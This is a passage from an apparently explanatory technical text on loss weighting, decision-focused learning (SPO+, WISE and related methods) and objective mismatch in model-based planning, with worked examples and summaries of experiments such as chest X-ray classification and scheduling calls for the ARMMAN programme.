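If the centres of the two clusters are four standard deviations apart, the weight of 7 gives an error rate of about 5.5 per cent in each class. Discarding 600 of the common examples would also balance the classes, consistent with Byrd and Lipton's finding that deletion works, but it wastes data and gives a higher error rate of about 9.1 per cent.

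Stromberg and colleagues also tested the idea on ResNet34, a widely used image network, with photographs of celebrities and of aircraft and trucks. As predicted, a last layer with fewer retraining examples per feature needed a larger weight. They aimed to minimize the error rate of the worse class. If one kind of error is more harmful than the other, the best weight will be different, but the usual formula may still give too small a weight.

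### Whether larger models remove the problem

Some people expect large networks not to need reweighting, since a large enough network should be able to represent the true relationship. Gogolashvili and colleagues argue that extra parameters bring a model closer to being well specified, but that flexible models can still be misspecified. They note that most studies that found weights unnecessary in flexible models had assumed the model was well specified.

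Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, repeat the argument that the negative findings came from tests on well-specified problems, and their results are consistent with it. They adapted models to 292 artificial shifts in tabular data, such as census and credit records. Weights made little difference for a flexible model built from many decision trees. In the group of most harmful shifts, further training on new examples improved its performance by 24.2 per cent without weights and by 24.5 per cent with the weights they propose. A linear model improved little or not at all on harmful shifts when trained without weights, but improved substantially with them. However, they did not test neural networks.

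The argument also doesn't explain all of Byrd and Lipton's results. They anticipated the objection and repeated the experiment with 5 per cent of the training labels in each class flipped, so that no boundary could separate the noisy classes in general. The network could still fit its training examples, and the weights still had little effect. The theorem of Zhai and colleagues requires the model to fit the training outcomes, but it doesn't require the model class to contain the truth.

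Weights can therefore make no difference either because the model class contains the truth, so they aren't needed, or because the model fits every training point, so they can't change it even if they are needed. The depot's quartic is an example of the second case. It has no training error, but no quartic passes through all six workloads, so the class is misspecified and the model makes the wrong decision at x = 1. Neither low training error nor being unchanged by reweighting is evidence that a model is right about new inputs.

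The developer can check whether scale has solved the problem by repeating the earlier comparison with a richer class, this time using several network sizes and held-out cases from the sensitive region. A larger network can't make up for missing examples or missing inputs. A later section covers the same question for larger reward models.

### Weights on classes and weights on inputs

Byrd and Lipton, Zhao and Thrampoulidis, and Stromberg and colleagues all weighted classes, which are outcomes. The previous section mostly covered weights on inputs, which leave the correct prediction at each input unchanged. Weighting outcomes changes the correct prediction. For example, extra weight on busy days raised the depot's best forecast at x = 1 from 11 to 13.

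In a simulation in *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift* (2022), a flexible model did as well without weights as with them when the frequencies of the inputs changed. When the frequencies of the outcomes changed, leaving out the weights raised the error however flexible the model was. If pneumonia becomes ten times as common, for instance, the same X-ray is more likely to come from a patient who has it, so a model that was exactly right before the change will now underestimate the probability of pneumonia.

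Because a class weight changes the correct prediction in a known way, a developer can leave it out of training and apply it afterwards. If the model gives class y a probability of q(y) and the class has a weight of w(y), the adjusted probability is

w(y) × q(y) / Σ w(z) × q(z),

where the sum runs over all classes z. Suppose a model gives an X-ray a 2 per cent chance of showing pneumonia, a 28 per cent chance of another finding and a 70 per cent chance of none. If missing pneumonia is 99 times as bad as any other mistake, pneumonia gets a weight of 99 and the others get 1. The products are 1.98, 0.28 and 0.70, which add up to 2.96. The adjusted probability of pneumonia is 1.98/2.96, or 67 per cent, so the system reports pneumonia. Had the model given pneumonia only 0.5 per cent, with the remainder on "no finding", the adjusted probability would have been 33 per cent and the system would have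 reported nothing.

The same formula handles a change in how common the classes are, with importance weights calculated for classes instead of inputs.

### Chest X-rays with pneumonia weighted 99 to 1

In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) compared the two ways of using class weights. They trained one group of networks on the weighted loss. They trained the other group on ordinary log loss, the penalty used in maximum likelihood, and then adjusted the predicted probabilities with the formula above. They judged both groups by the weighted loss.

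They used 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with either one of 14 diseases or "no finding", to train a 121-layer network pretrained on ordinary photographs. In separate experiments, they gave a weight of 99 to pneumonia, to each of three other diseases, and to the hardest class in each of two sets of everyday images. For the everyday images, they fine-tuned a vision transformer with 86 million parameters. Another X-ray experiment weighted every disease by its rarity. They scaled the weights so that a model that predicted only the class frequencies would start with the same loss under either method. The table gives averages over five training runs. The score in the last two columns measures correct classifications, with more weight on the emphasised class.

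| Emphasised class | Weighted loss, weighted training | Weighted loss, adjusted afterwards | Score, weighted training | Score, adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| All, by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
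| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Plain training with adjustment had the lower weighted loss in every experiment, by 7 per cent for pneumonia and 27 per cent for cats. In every experiment except infiltration, the worst of its five runs beat the best of the five runs with weighted training. The scores for actual classifications differed much less, and for two diseases they were the same to three decimal places. These scores are also noisier because positive cases are rare. Pneumonia appears in about 0.3 per cent of the images, so a test set of about 18,000 contains only about 55 cases.

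For each run, Autor and colleagues reported the best result at any point in training, and the X-ray networks reached it within the first ten passes. Weighted training did worse even at its best point, so the result can't be explained simply by the weights losing their effect as training continued. They picked that point using the test data, which makes the results of both methods look somewhat better than they would in practice.

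The adjustment is essential. Without it, the plainly trained networks did clearly worse on the weighted loss than the weighted ones.

Autor and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing what a network learns about an image from the class it then chooses. A weight of 99 gives the right choice, but they argue that it weakens the incentive to learn, meaning the amount by which the training loss falls when the network's probabilities become more informative. For example, if a better model splits a group of patients with a 50 per cent chance of pneumonia into two equal groups with chances of 25 and 75 per cent, the ordinary loss with only two classes falls by 19 per cent. With the 99-to-1 weights, the best output is 99 per cent for the whole group before the split and 97.1 and 99.7 per cent for the two groups after it, and the weighted loss falls by only 10 per cent.

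But the effect reverses at more extreme probabilities, as they acknowledge. Splitting a group with a 1 per cent chance of pneumonia into groups with chances of 0.5 and 1.5 per cent lowers the weighted loss by 5.0 per cent and the ordinary loss by only 2.4 per cent. With these weights the decision changes at 1 per cent, so weighted training puts more emphasis on distinctions that affect the decision and less on others. For the explanation to hold, learning to tell patients with a 25 per cent chance from those with a 75 per cent chance must also help the network with patients near 1 per cent. That is plausible, since both tasks may depend on the same features of the image, but the experiments don't test it.

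Noise could also explain the result. With 0.3 per cent of the examples weighted 99 to 1, the effective sample size is only about 5.5 per cent of the data, or roughly 3,500 of the 64,000 training images, whereas plain training weights every image equally. Autor and colleagues doubt this explanation because, if it were right, the plain networks should have done better even without adjustment, and they didn't. But unadjusted probabilities estimate a different quantity from the one the weighted loss targets, so their poor result is weak evidence of how noisy they are. The recommendation for developers is the same under either explanation.

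The study has no direct implication for weights on inputs. A formula applied after training can't replace them, because the correct prediction hasn't changed and the model is wrong in a region that matters. Large input weights may still harm learning in a similar way if they leave most of the data with little influence on the features the network learns. Training the whole network without weights and then retraining the last layer with input weights would avoid that, but none of these experiments tried it.

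### Choosing a method

The developer can first check whether reweighting affects the network's decisions by training it with two very different sets of weights, using several random seeds for each and stopping when training normally would. If decisions differ no more between the two sets of weights than between seeds, tuning the weights further is pointless.

If the costs of errors differ by class or the class frequencies change, and the model produces probabilities, the best starting point is to train without weights and adjust afterwards. A hospital can then change its cost ratio without retraining the model. If a model has already been trained with class weights, dividing each output by its class weight and rescaling the results to add up to 1 approximately recovers the ordinary probabilities. Adjustment depends on the probabilities being calibrated, meaning that predicted chances match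 actual frequencies, and the developer should check this near the decision threshold. With a threshold of 1 per cent, a network that outputs 0.5 per cent for patients whose true rate is 2 per cent will miss them, even if its probabilities are accurate everywhere else.

If the weights depend on the inputs, adjustment isn't available, but weighting with early stopping is worth trying. The stopping point then becomes part of the correction, so the developer should choose it together with the weights and any L2 penalty, to minimize decision loss on held-out cases with full importance weights. Stopping when ordinary validation loss is lowest could end training before the network has learned the sensitive region, or after the weights' effect has faded. The developer can instead retrain the last layer if there are enough fresh examples for the number of features it uses.

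Changing the loss makes sense when the network has to train until it fits every training example. Stromberg and colleagues cite theoretical work on one such loss, the vector scaling loss, which overcomes the weakness of ordinary weights in models with more parameters than examples. It can multiply each class's margin by a separate factor, and unlike a fixed shift of log w, a factor doesn't become negligible as margins grow. In the two-example problem, doubling the negative example's margin inside the loss eventually moves the boundary to −1/3, where it stays. The factor has no simple relation to the cost of an error, so the developer has to tune it on held-out decisions.

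Switching to a loss based on decision cost doesn't automatically solve the problem. A network that reproduces every training outcome already has the lowest possible decision cost on the training data, even if it makes poor decisions on new inputs.

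## Training the model on the cost of its decisions

An input weight makes errors at one input count more than errors at another, but it applies equally to a prediction that is 3 minutes too high and one that is 3 minutes too low. In the earlier example, three routes take 10, 12 and 20 minutes. Predicting 13 for the first route sends the driver down the second and wastes 2 minutes, while predicting 7 does no harm. The harm also depends on the predictions for the other routes, which an input weight can't account for either. If the model overestimated the second route by 3 minutes as well, the driver would still take the first.

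The alternative is to train the model on the cost of the decisions it leads to, which operations researchers call *decision-focused learning*.

### One training step

As before, v is the list of true costs, v̂ is the list of predicted costs, and w*(v̂) is the plan with the lowest predicted cost. Each training step has four parts.

1. The model predicts v̂ from the inputs.
2. A solver finds w*(v̂).
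3. The training program scores that plan at the true costs, v · w*(v̂).
4. The program works out how the score would change if each prediction changed slightly, converts this into a gradient for the model's parameters, and adjusts them to lower the score.

The third part requires the true cost of every option the solver might pick. Liu notes that these costs may not be fully observable. For example, a delivery firm that records times only on the routes its drivers took can't directly measure the cost of the others.

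The fourth part fails for linear problems. With predictions of 13, 12 and 20 minutes, the driver takes the second route. Lowering the first prediction from 13 to 12.9 doesn't change that, so the decision loss stays at 2 minutes and its slope is zero. The loss jumps to zero only when the first prediction falls below 12, and it has no slope at the jump. Gradient descent therefore gets no information about which way to move.

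Some decisions don't have this problem. In the investment example, the action changes smoothly with the prediction, and training on decision cost is the same as training on the weighted squared error described earlier.

### The SPO+ loss

Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, replaced the decision loss with a *surrogate*, a loss that is easier to minimise and stands in for the real one. Their SPO+ loss is

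max over w of [(v − 2v̂) · w] + 2v̂ · w*(v) − v · w*(v),

where w ranges over all feasible plans. It is never smaller than the decision loss, and it is convex in the predictions, so it has no false low points as v̂ varies. A usable gradient is

2 × (w*(v) − w*(2v̂ − v)).

The list 2v̂ − v equals the true costs plus twice the prediction error. The gradient therefore compares the best plan with the plan the solver would choose if every error were twice as large.

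For the three routes, 2v̂ − v is (16, 12, 20), so the solver returns the second route, although the first is actually best. The gradient with respect to the predictions is 2 × [(1, 0, 0) − (0, 1, 0)] = (2, −2, 0), and the SPO+ loss is −12 + 26 − 10 = 4. A step of size 0.3 moves the predictions to 12.4, 12.6 and 20. The driver now takes the first route, so the decision loss is zero, but the SPO+ loss is still 1.6. It reaches zero when the first two predictions are 12 and 13, where the first route would still tie for best if the errors doubled. In a real model, the step changes the parameters instead of the predictions. For example, if the first prediction is bx and x = 2, the gradient for b is the first prediction's gradient times x, or 2 × 2 = 4.

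SPO+ also solves the original depot problem. Let the cost of sending a crew, relative to not sending one, be −1 when the depot needs a crew and 1 when it doesn't. If s is the model's score in favour of sending, the SPO+ loss is the larger of 0 and 1 − 2s when a crew is needed, and the larger of 0 and 1 + 2s otherwise. The line s = x − 0.5 has zero loss and gives the right decision in all six situations. The workload of 50 at x = 5 no longer pulls the line towards it, because the loss uses only the fact that a crew is needed there.

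When the depot needs crews only at the two ends, SPO+ does less well. The line with the lowest SPO+ loss is flat at −0.5 and gives two wrong calls, while another line gives only one. Elmachtoub and Grigas proved that, under mild conditions, minimising SPO+ also minimises the decision loss, and *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (2021) shows how close a model's SPO+ loss must be to the minimum to guarantee good decisions. But this consistency property assumes that the model can take any form. When the model class is misspecified, SPO+ often helps but doesn't always find the best model in the class.

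### Smoothing the optimiser

A second approach changes the solver so that its answer varies gradually. One way is to add a penalty on the squared size of the plan and minimise

v̂ · w + (γ/2) × ‖w‖²,

where γ sets the amount of smoothing. Suppose a dispatcher can split traffic between the three routes, the predictions are again 13, 12 and 20, and γ is 4. The smoothed solver sends 37.5 per cent of the traffic down the first route and 62.5 per cent down the second. The average true time is 11.25 minutes. Each minute taken off the first prediction now moves another 12.5 per cent of the traffic to the first route and saves 0.25 minutes, so the gradient points the right way. If γ is only 0.5, the solver sends everyone down the second route and the gradient is zero again.

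Another way is to add random noise to the predictions, solve the problem several times and average the plans. Both methods require choosing how much to smooth. There is no gradient if the smoothing is too weak, while too much trains the model for a decision rule that differs from the one in use. *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* points out that earlier methods used the quadratic penalty only in training and the original solver afterwards.

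### Learning the loss

A third approach fits a simple formula to the regret and uses it as the training loss. *Leaving the Nest* (Shah, Wilder and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. The developer generates candidate predictions by adding noise to the true values, runs the solver on each candidate and records the regret. The developer then fits the formula to these records. It might be a squared error with separate weights for predictions that are too high and too low. This approach needs a working solver but not the solver's derivatives, so it applies to almost any decision problem.

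Shah and colleagues report that models trained with an unrestricted neural network as the learned loss can do worse than random guessing, because the loss may be low for predictions far from the true values. They therefore restrict the loss to convex functions whose minimum is at the true value.

They also prove that fitting separate weights to each training case can lead to wrong decisions even with unlimited data. Suppose a resource is worth 0.2 to person B, while to person A it is worth 1 with a probability of 15 per cent and otherwise nothing. A's average value is 0.15, so B should get the resource. Now suppose the developer creates trial predictions by adding noise between −1 and 1 to A's true value, then fits a weighted squared error to the regret they cause. The weight is about 0.33 for cases where A's value is 1 and 0.17 where it is 0. The best prediction for A under these weights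 is 0.26, so A gets the resource. Weighting by outcomes caused the same distortion at the depot.

Shah and colleagues remove it by making the weights depend on the inputs alone. They also generate the candidate predictions from models instead of by adding noise to the true values, so that the loss is accurate for errors a model would make. Their method matched or beat earlier ones in four test problems, and in two of them it needed about a tenth as many samples as comparable methods. Its advantage over the best alternative was largest, at nearly 200 per cent, in a problem where realistic predictions were far from the true values.

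### A loss that needs no solver

Most of these methods call the solver at every training step, which can be slow. Wan and Liu (2026), in *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*, avoid this by using two properties that all problems with linear costs share. As noted earlier, only the ratios of the predicted costs affect the decision. Multiplying every true cost by a positive number also multiplies the decision loss by that number. Their loss, called WISE, is

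‖v‖ × ‖v̂ − v/‖v‖‖²,

where ‖v‖ is the length of the cost vector. The model learns the direction of the costs, with more weight on cases where the costs are large.

This weight depends on the outcome, which would normally distort the average, but here the division by ‖v‖ cancels the distortion. Suppose two routes cost either (3, 4) or (42, 40), with equal probability. The average costs are 22.5 and 22, so the second route is better. Averaging the directions without weights gives 0.66 and 0.74, which favours the first route. With the weights, the best prediction is (45, 44)/63, or about 0.71 and 0.70, which favours the second.

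WISE doesn't use information about which plans are feasible, so it can't concentrate on the boundaries between them. Wan and Liu compared it with other methods at finding the shortest path across a five-by-five grid with 40 road segments. Every method fitted a linear model to five features. The true costs were a polynomial in those features, and a higher degree meant worse misspecification. The table shows the average loss over 20 trials with 1,600 training examples. The loss is the extra cost of the chosen path, as a percentage of the cost of the path that a planner who knew the actual costs would have chosen. Part of it is therefore unavoidable, and only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

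| Method | Loss, degree 1 | Loss, degree 4 | Loss, degree 8 | Training time, degree 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 15.5% | 8.8% | 21.6% | 11 s |
| WISE | 15.6% | 8.0% | 14.6% | 13 s |
| LAVA | 16.7% | 8.1% | 11.5% | 49 s |
| SPO+ | 15.6% | 7.6% | 10.3% | 1,048 s |
| Random smoothing (PFY) | 15.8% | 7.6% | 10.4% | 1,379 s |
| Interpolated loss (DBB) | 19.7% | 17.1% | 29.2% | 1,994 s |

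Decision-based training did not help when the linear model was right. At degree 8, SPO+ had roughly half the loss of least squares, and WISE achieved about 63 per cent of that improvement while taking almost the same time as least squares. LAVA, which compares the best plan for each training example with neighbouring plans, performed nearly as well as SPO+ in a twentieth of the time, but it needs those best plans in advance.

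DBB, which replaces the stepped decision loss with a continuous interpolation, did worse than least squares throughout. Wan and Liu ran it at a single setting, so better tuning might help, but the result shows that training on decisions doesn't always beat least squares. The gains from training on decisions were smaller on other problems. When choosing items for a knapsack with two capacity limits, SPO+ lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.7 per cent with costs of degree 4 and 800 examples. In a portfolio problem, where small prediction errors cause only small changes in the plan, the methods differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

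### Keeping the smoothing in use

*Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* keeps the quadratic penalty when the model is in use, as a hedge against prediction errors. The penalty spreads the plan over several options, and the paper shows that planning with it is equivalent to planning for the worst case within some distance of the prediction. The RSPO+ loss adapts SPO+ to planning with this penalty. RSPO+ made the best decisions on nonlinear costs in the experiment described earlier, despite its higher prediction error.

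The task in that experiment was to plan shipments over 100 supply links, with only 80 training examples and 60 features. One competing method trained with ordinary SPO+ and added the penalty afterwards. It performed about as well as RSPO+ when costs were linear, but fell further behind as they became less linear. This suggests that training the model for the decision rule in use helps, beyond the benefit of the penalty itself. RSPO+'s advantage was also larger with less data and more links.

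Some of the higher prediction error may be harmless. In the version of RSPO+ for which the paper proves consistency, the ideal prediction is twice the true average cost. This produces a large prediction error, but doubling every cost doesn't change the ranking of the options.

### Scheduling calls to mothers in India

Field evidence shows better than simulations how much the choice of training loss matters in practice. The Indian non-profit ARMMAN sends new and expectant mothers weekly automated health messages, and its staff can telephone only some of them to encourage them to keep listening. A model predicts how each mother's engagement will change with and without a call. The scheduler then ranks the mothers by the *Whittle index*, which estimates the value of calling each mother this week.

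*Decisions and Deployment* (2026) compares three groups: one with no service calls, one with calls scheduled by an accuracy-trained model, and one with calls scheduled by a decision-trained model. The outcome is the total number of engagement drops over the study.

| Group | Drops prevented, compared with no calls | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| No service calls | (1,765 drops occurred) | |
| Accuracy-trained model | 181 | 10% |
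| Decision-trained model | 560 | 31% |

The decision-trained schedule prevented about three times as many drops as the accuracy-trained schedule. It had 379 (24 per cent) fewer drops. The counts measure listening rather than health, and they show the effect of training only to the extent that the groups were the same size and alike at the start.

The benefit of calls can also vary between studies. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) found 32 per cent fewer drops over seven weeks with calls scheduled by a similar ranking than with no calls, and 28 per cent fewer than when staff called mothers in rotation. It didn't test decision-based training. Comparing its 32 per cent with the later study's 31 per cent would wrongly suggest that the training method made no difference, so the useful comparison is within the later study.

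Changing the training loss can also change who gets a call. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022), a simulation study for the same programme, recommends checking both kinds of model for bias, because both use demographic features to predict engagement.

### The case for training on accuracy

The strongest argument for accuracy is that other people can reuse an accurate forecast. A travel-time forecast may serve drivers, bus companies and ambulance dispatchers, who have different options and lose different amounts from a delay. In the SPO+ example, the final predictions were 12 and 13 minutes for roads that take 10 and 12, which still lead drivers to the faster road. But if a train that takes 11 minutes becomes available, a driver using these predictions will take it and lose a minute, while an accurate forecast would have kept the driver on the 10-minute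 road.

The costs used in training may also be wrong from the start. A model trained on decision cost learns that mistake, whereas accurate probabilities allow the adjustment after training described earlier. Training on accuracy also takes much less computation, by a factor of about 95 compared with SPO+ in the shortest-path test. It also learns faster when the model class is right, which Liu attributes to the information lost by training only on decisions and their costs.

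These arguments are weaker when a model serves one stable decision and has to stay simple. The depot gains nothing from a forecast that would suit another depot. Someone who keeps the training data can also fit a separate model for each use, or use an accurate forecast for general purposes and a decision-trained one for the most valuable decision. Under misspecification, a model trained for accuracy doesn't serve every user well either, because minimizing squared error makes one particular compromise among their thresholds.

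### One predictor for many losses

Learning theorists have studied whether a single model can do better than that compromise. An *omnipredictor* is a model whose predictions let each user do about as well as the best rule in a benchmark class, for every loss in a given family. If p(x) is the prediction, k(p(x)) the action that minimises a user's expected loss ℓ according to that prediction, and C the benchmark class, the requirement is

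average of ℓ(k(p(x)), y) ≤ lowest average of ℓ(c(x), y) over rules c in C, plus a small ε.

The same p has to satisfy this for every ℓ in the family. Users change only k, which doesn't require retraining.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the model's recommended actions do at least as well as every rule in C if, for each loss, its probabilities correctly estimate both the average loss of those actions and the average loss of every rule in C. Under the model's probabilities, the recommended actions are at least as good as any rule in C. Since the estimated averages are correct for both, this is also true in reality. Calibration guarantees the first estimate to be correct, but not the second. For example, a forecast that gives everyone the average probability is calibrated, but a rule that uses the inputs may do much better.

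The depot shows why the predictor usually has to be richer than the benchmark class. Suppose three managers have the original workloads of 8, 11, 12, 13, 14 and 50, but need an extra crew above 10, above 12.5 and above 30. Each manager can be served without error by some line, and the line 8 + 4.5x works for the thresholds of 10 and 30 together, but no line works for all three. To be right at x = 1 for the first manager and at x = 2 for the second, a line needs a slope below 2.5. Its prediction at x = 5 is then below 20, which is too low for the third. The line with a marker for x = 5 works for all three managers.

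Omniprediction requires a more flexible predictor, a family of losses and a benchmark class chosen in advance, and enough data to check the averages for all of them. A developer therefore can't use it to keep a misspecified model and satisfy everyone. The guarantee is only relative to the benchmark class C, so if every rule in C is poor, the omnipredictor may be poor too. It also holds only under the conditions the data came from. In its basic form, the guarantee assumes each case has a separate loss, so it doesn't cover a shared limit such as the number of calls ARMMAN's staff can make in a week.

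### How failures show

When training is unstable, results differ widely between runs. In the shortest-path test at degree 8 with 200 examples, DBB had an average loss of 79 per cent, with a standard deviation of 28 points across trials. Least squares averaged 24 per cent, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Another sign of instability is a surrogate loss that keeps falling while the cost of the decisions doesn't. The developer should therefore train with several random seeds and track decision cost on held-out cases.

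The starting point also matters. *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* refined two models by gradient descent on the smoothed decision cost, one starting from SPO+ and the other from RSPO+. Their final training losses were almost equal, but the one that started from RSPO+ made better decisions on new data. Most of its improvement came within the first ten steps, so briefly refining a good starting model may be enough.

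A model can make good decisions even when its predictions no longer estimate the outcome, so the problem is easy to miss. WISE produces numbers without units, and the decision-trained portfolio model described earlier needed unrealistic return estimates to reach the best split. Developers can detect the problem by comparing average predictions with average outcomes, overall and within regions. If the averages differ, the outputs are scores for one decision, and the developer should label them as such so that nobody reads them as minutes or returns.

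A change in costs can reverse the ranking of two models. In the warehouse example, the decision-trained normal distribution with a standard deviation of 54.7 led to a better order than the likelihood fit. If the cost of a missing unit falls from 19 to 4, the best order becomes 100. The decision-trained distribution now leads to an order of 156 and a regret of 28, while the likelihood fit leads to an order of 135 and a regret of about 18. Another normal distribution, with nearly all demand close to 200, was as good as the decision-trained one at the old costs but would now have a regret of about 50. Training on the old costs gave no reason to prefer the distribution with a standard deviation of 54.7 to this one.

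Before using a decision-trained model, the developer can vary the costs and constraints over a plausible range, recompute the decisions and compare them with those of an accuracy-trained model. If the decision-trained model's decisions are no longer better somewhere in that range, the developer can add a multiple of the squared error to its training loss, which keeps the predictions closer to the actual values. The developer can choose the multiple with the lowest average decision cost over the range, and keep the accuracy-trained model if no multiple gives a lower average cost than it does.

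## Learned models used for planning

In most of the earlier examples, a decision did not affect later inputs. But each action a robot takes changes the state in which it must choose the next one. To plan a sequence of actions, a program uses a dynamics model to predict the state after the first action, then feeds that prediction back into the model to predict the state after the second, and so on. It scores the result and repeats this for many sequences. It usually carries out only the first few actions of the best sequence, then plans again from the state it has actually reached. A program can also use the model to train a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every state, although a planner and its model together also amount to a policy.

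### Compounding errors and over-optimistic plans

Suppose a model's one-step forecast of a robot's position is always 1 centimetre too high. If the system carries existing errors forward unchanged, the ten-step forecast is off by 10 centimetres. If each step magnifies the existing error by 20 per cent, as can happen in an unstable system, the forecast is off by 26 centimetres. If each step shrinks it by 20 per cent, the forecast is off by only 4.5 centimetres. The one-step error is the same in all three cases. Replanning limits the effect of these errors, but the planner still chooses its first actions from the long forecast.

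Wei and colleagues quote a bound on the gap between a policy's *return* in the model and in reality. The return is the total reward, with rewards discounted by a factor γ for each step they lie in the future. If no reward exceeds R in size and ε is the model's average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth on the training data, the gap is at most

√2 × γR / (1 − γ)² × √ε

plus a similar term that grows as the policy departs from the one that collected the data. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the return can't exceed 100. To guarantee a gap below 10, even for the policy that collected the data, ε must be below about 0.0000005. If the noise is bell-shaped, this means forecasts that are off by about a thousandth of its standard deviation. The bound supports training for accuracy in principle, but a misspecified model may never get that close. Greater accuracy on old data doesn't reduce the second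 term at all.

A planner also tends to pick plans whose value the model overestimates. Suppose the model correctly values one familiar plan at 11, and there are 100 untried plans, each worth 10. The model's estimates for the untried plans have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The highest of these estimates is about 12.5 on average, so the planner almost always picks an untried plan and gets 10 instead of 11. This happens even though the errors average out over all the plans, because the planner picks the untried plan with the largest positive error. An uncertainty penalty that subtracts 2 from the estimate for every untried plan cuts the chance of this mistake to about 13 per cent. But it would usually also rule out an untried plan that was really worth 12.

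Neither problem requires a misspecified model, since noise from limited data can cause both.

### Why the right weights are circular

An importance weight for planning is the ratio of how often the policy reaches a state and action to how often that pair appears in the training data. These weights are circular, because they depend on the policy, which depends on the model, which is trained using the weights.

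Suppose a delivery robot can take a left or a right corridor, and its wheels slip on a share θ of its steps. The return is 10 − 10θ on the left and 12 − 20θ on the right. The true θ is 0.4 on the left and 0.1 on the right, so the returns are 6 and 10 and the robot should go right. The model is misspecified because it assumes the same slip rate in both corridors.

If half the data come from each corridor, the fitted slip rate is 0.25. The model predicts returns of 7.5 on the left and 7 on the right, so the robot goes left. As it collects more data there, the fitted rate rises towards 0.4 and the predicted returns fall towards 6 and 4. The model is then exactly right about the corridor the robot uses, but the regret is 4. If more than two-thirds of the original data had come from the right corridor, the fitted rate would have been below 0.2. The robot would have gone right, and new data would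 have moved the rate towards 0.1. Each final model is the best fit to the data its own policy produces, so checking that fit can't distinguish the two models.

Wei and colleagues describe several methods that alternate between updating the weights, the model and the policy. PDML keeps all past policies and gives more weight to data from those that resemble the current one. Its developers had found that a model trained equally on all data was less accurate on the newest data than overall. TOM weights recorded transitions so that the model visits states and actions about as often as the current policy would in reality. On simulated robots, it learned from fewer interactions than PDML and achieved higher final returns. AMPL is designed for cases where no new data can be collected, and it also penalises the policy for straying from the data. GAMPS gives more weight to transitions that strongly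 influence how the policy should change.

These methods keep the weights up to date, but they don't guarantee the best result. In the corridor example, weighting by the current policy would only strengthen the robot's preference for the left. The developer could start from several sets of weights and compare the robot's actual returns, or fit a separate slip rate for each corridor. Some methods also multiply together the ratios of action probabilities from every step of a sequence, which can produce extreme weights. For example, a ratio of 1.1 at each of 50 steps gives a weight of about 117.

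### The cartpole and half-cheetah experiments

The founding study of objective mismatch used two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart (cartpole) and making a two-legged figure run (half-cheetah). Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 cartpole models and 2,400 half-cheetah models and measured the average reward a planner earned with each over 10 trials. They compared this reward with the model's likelihood on three kinds of data: expert runs, data collected while learning the task, and points spread over the whole range of states and actions.

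On expert data, models with higher likelihood tended to earn more reward, though with many exceptions. On data covering the whole range, there was no clear relationship. This is partly expected because likelihood on the broader data also counts errors in states that a competent controller never enters. Even so, a developer who validates models on broad data may choose the wrong one.

They also retrained 50 cartpole models of each type and tested the controller after every pass through the data. With models that predicted probability distributions, the reward peaked and then fell, while the validation loss was still improving slowly after 500 passes. Stopping at the lowest validation loss would have missed the best controller.

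In another experiment, they deliberately searched for an accurate model that controlled the cart badly. They started with a model that earned a reward of 176 and changed only its last layer, about 1 per cent of its parameters. The search aimed to lower the reward and heavily penalised any loss of likelihood. The reward fell to 98 over five trials, while the likelihood rose slightly. In the example they plotted, the planned actions changed little except at one moment. This shows that high likelihood doesn't guarantee good control, but ordinary training may rarely produce such a model. The result also doesn't demonstrate misspecification, because the original model had the same architecture and controlled the cart well.

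To remedy this, Lambert and colleagues weighted training points by e^(−d), where d is the distance to the nearest point of an expert trajectory. A point at distance 1 gets 37 per cent of the full weight, and one at distance 3 gets 5 per cent. They tested this on cartpole with between 10 and 2,500 training points. The weighting helped with small data sets but made results more variable with larger ones. Models trained only on points very close to the expert trajectory did worse, because they were unreliable when the controller strayed from it. The method also needs an expert trajectory in advance, which someone still learning the task doesn't have. Lambert and colleagues left an iterative version to future work.

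### Models that only have to predict values

Instead of changing how much each transition counts, a developer can change what the model has to get right. The *value* of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state onwards. A planner that chooses actions by their expected value needs the average value of the next state, not the next state itself. Wei and colleagues describe a loss that Farahmand and colleagues proposed in 2017 for this purpose. In its expected form it is

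max over V in a chosen set of (E[V(s′)] − Ê[V(s′)])²,

where E averages over the true next states and Ê over the model's. A model is *value-equivalent* to the environment if it gives the right values for all the policies and value functions under consideration, even if it predicts the wrong states.

Suppose a van can end its trip at a north or a south depot. Road 1 costs 1 and leads north with probability 0.7, while road 2 costs 0.5 and leads north with probability 0.4. If the value is 5 at either depot, road 1 is worth 4 and road 2 is worth 4.5. A model that gives both roads a 0.2 chance of leading north still gets these values right. Its likelihood is poor, but its loss on the values is zero, and a planner using it chooses the better road.

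If the van gets a new task in which the north depot is worth 8 and the south depot 2, road 1 is worth 6.2 − 1 = 5.2 and road 2 is worth 4.4 − 0.5 = 3.9. The model's estimates are 2.2 and 2.7, so the van takes road 2, with a regret of 1.3. An accurate model would have worked for the new task without retraining.

Errors in the estimated values can hide errors in the model. In the same example, if the depots are really worth 8 and 2 but an early estimate puts both at 5, the loss is zero whatever the model predicts about the roads. The loss therefore can't correct the model until the estimate improves. Taking the worst case over several value functions protects against this, but it also leaves less room for errors in the model. If the set includes every function between −1 and 1, the loss for a road is 4 × (p − p̂)², where p and p̂ are the true and predicted chances of going north, so it is zero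 only if the model is fully accurate.

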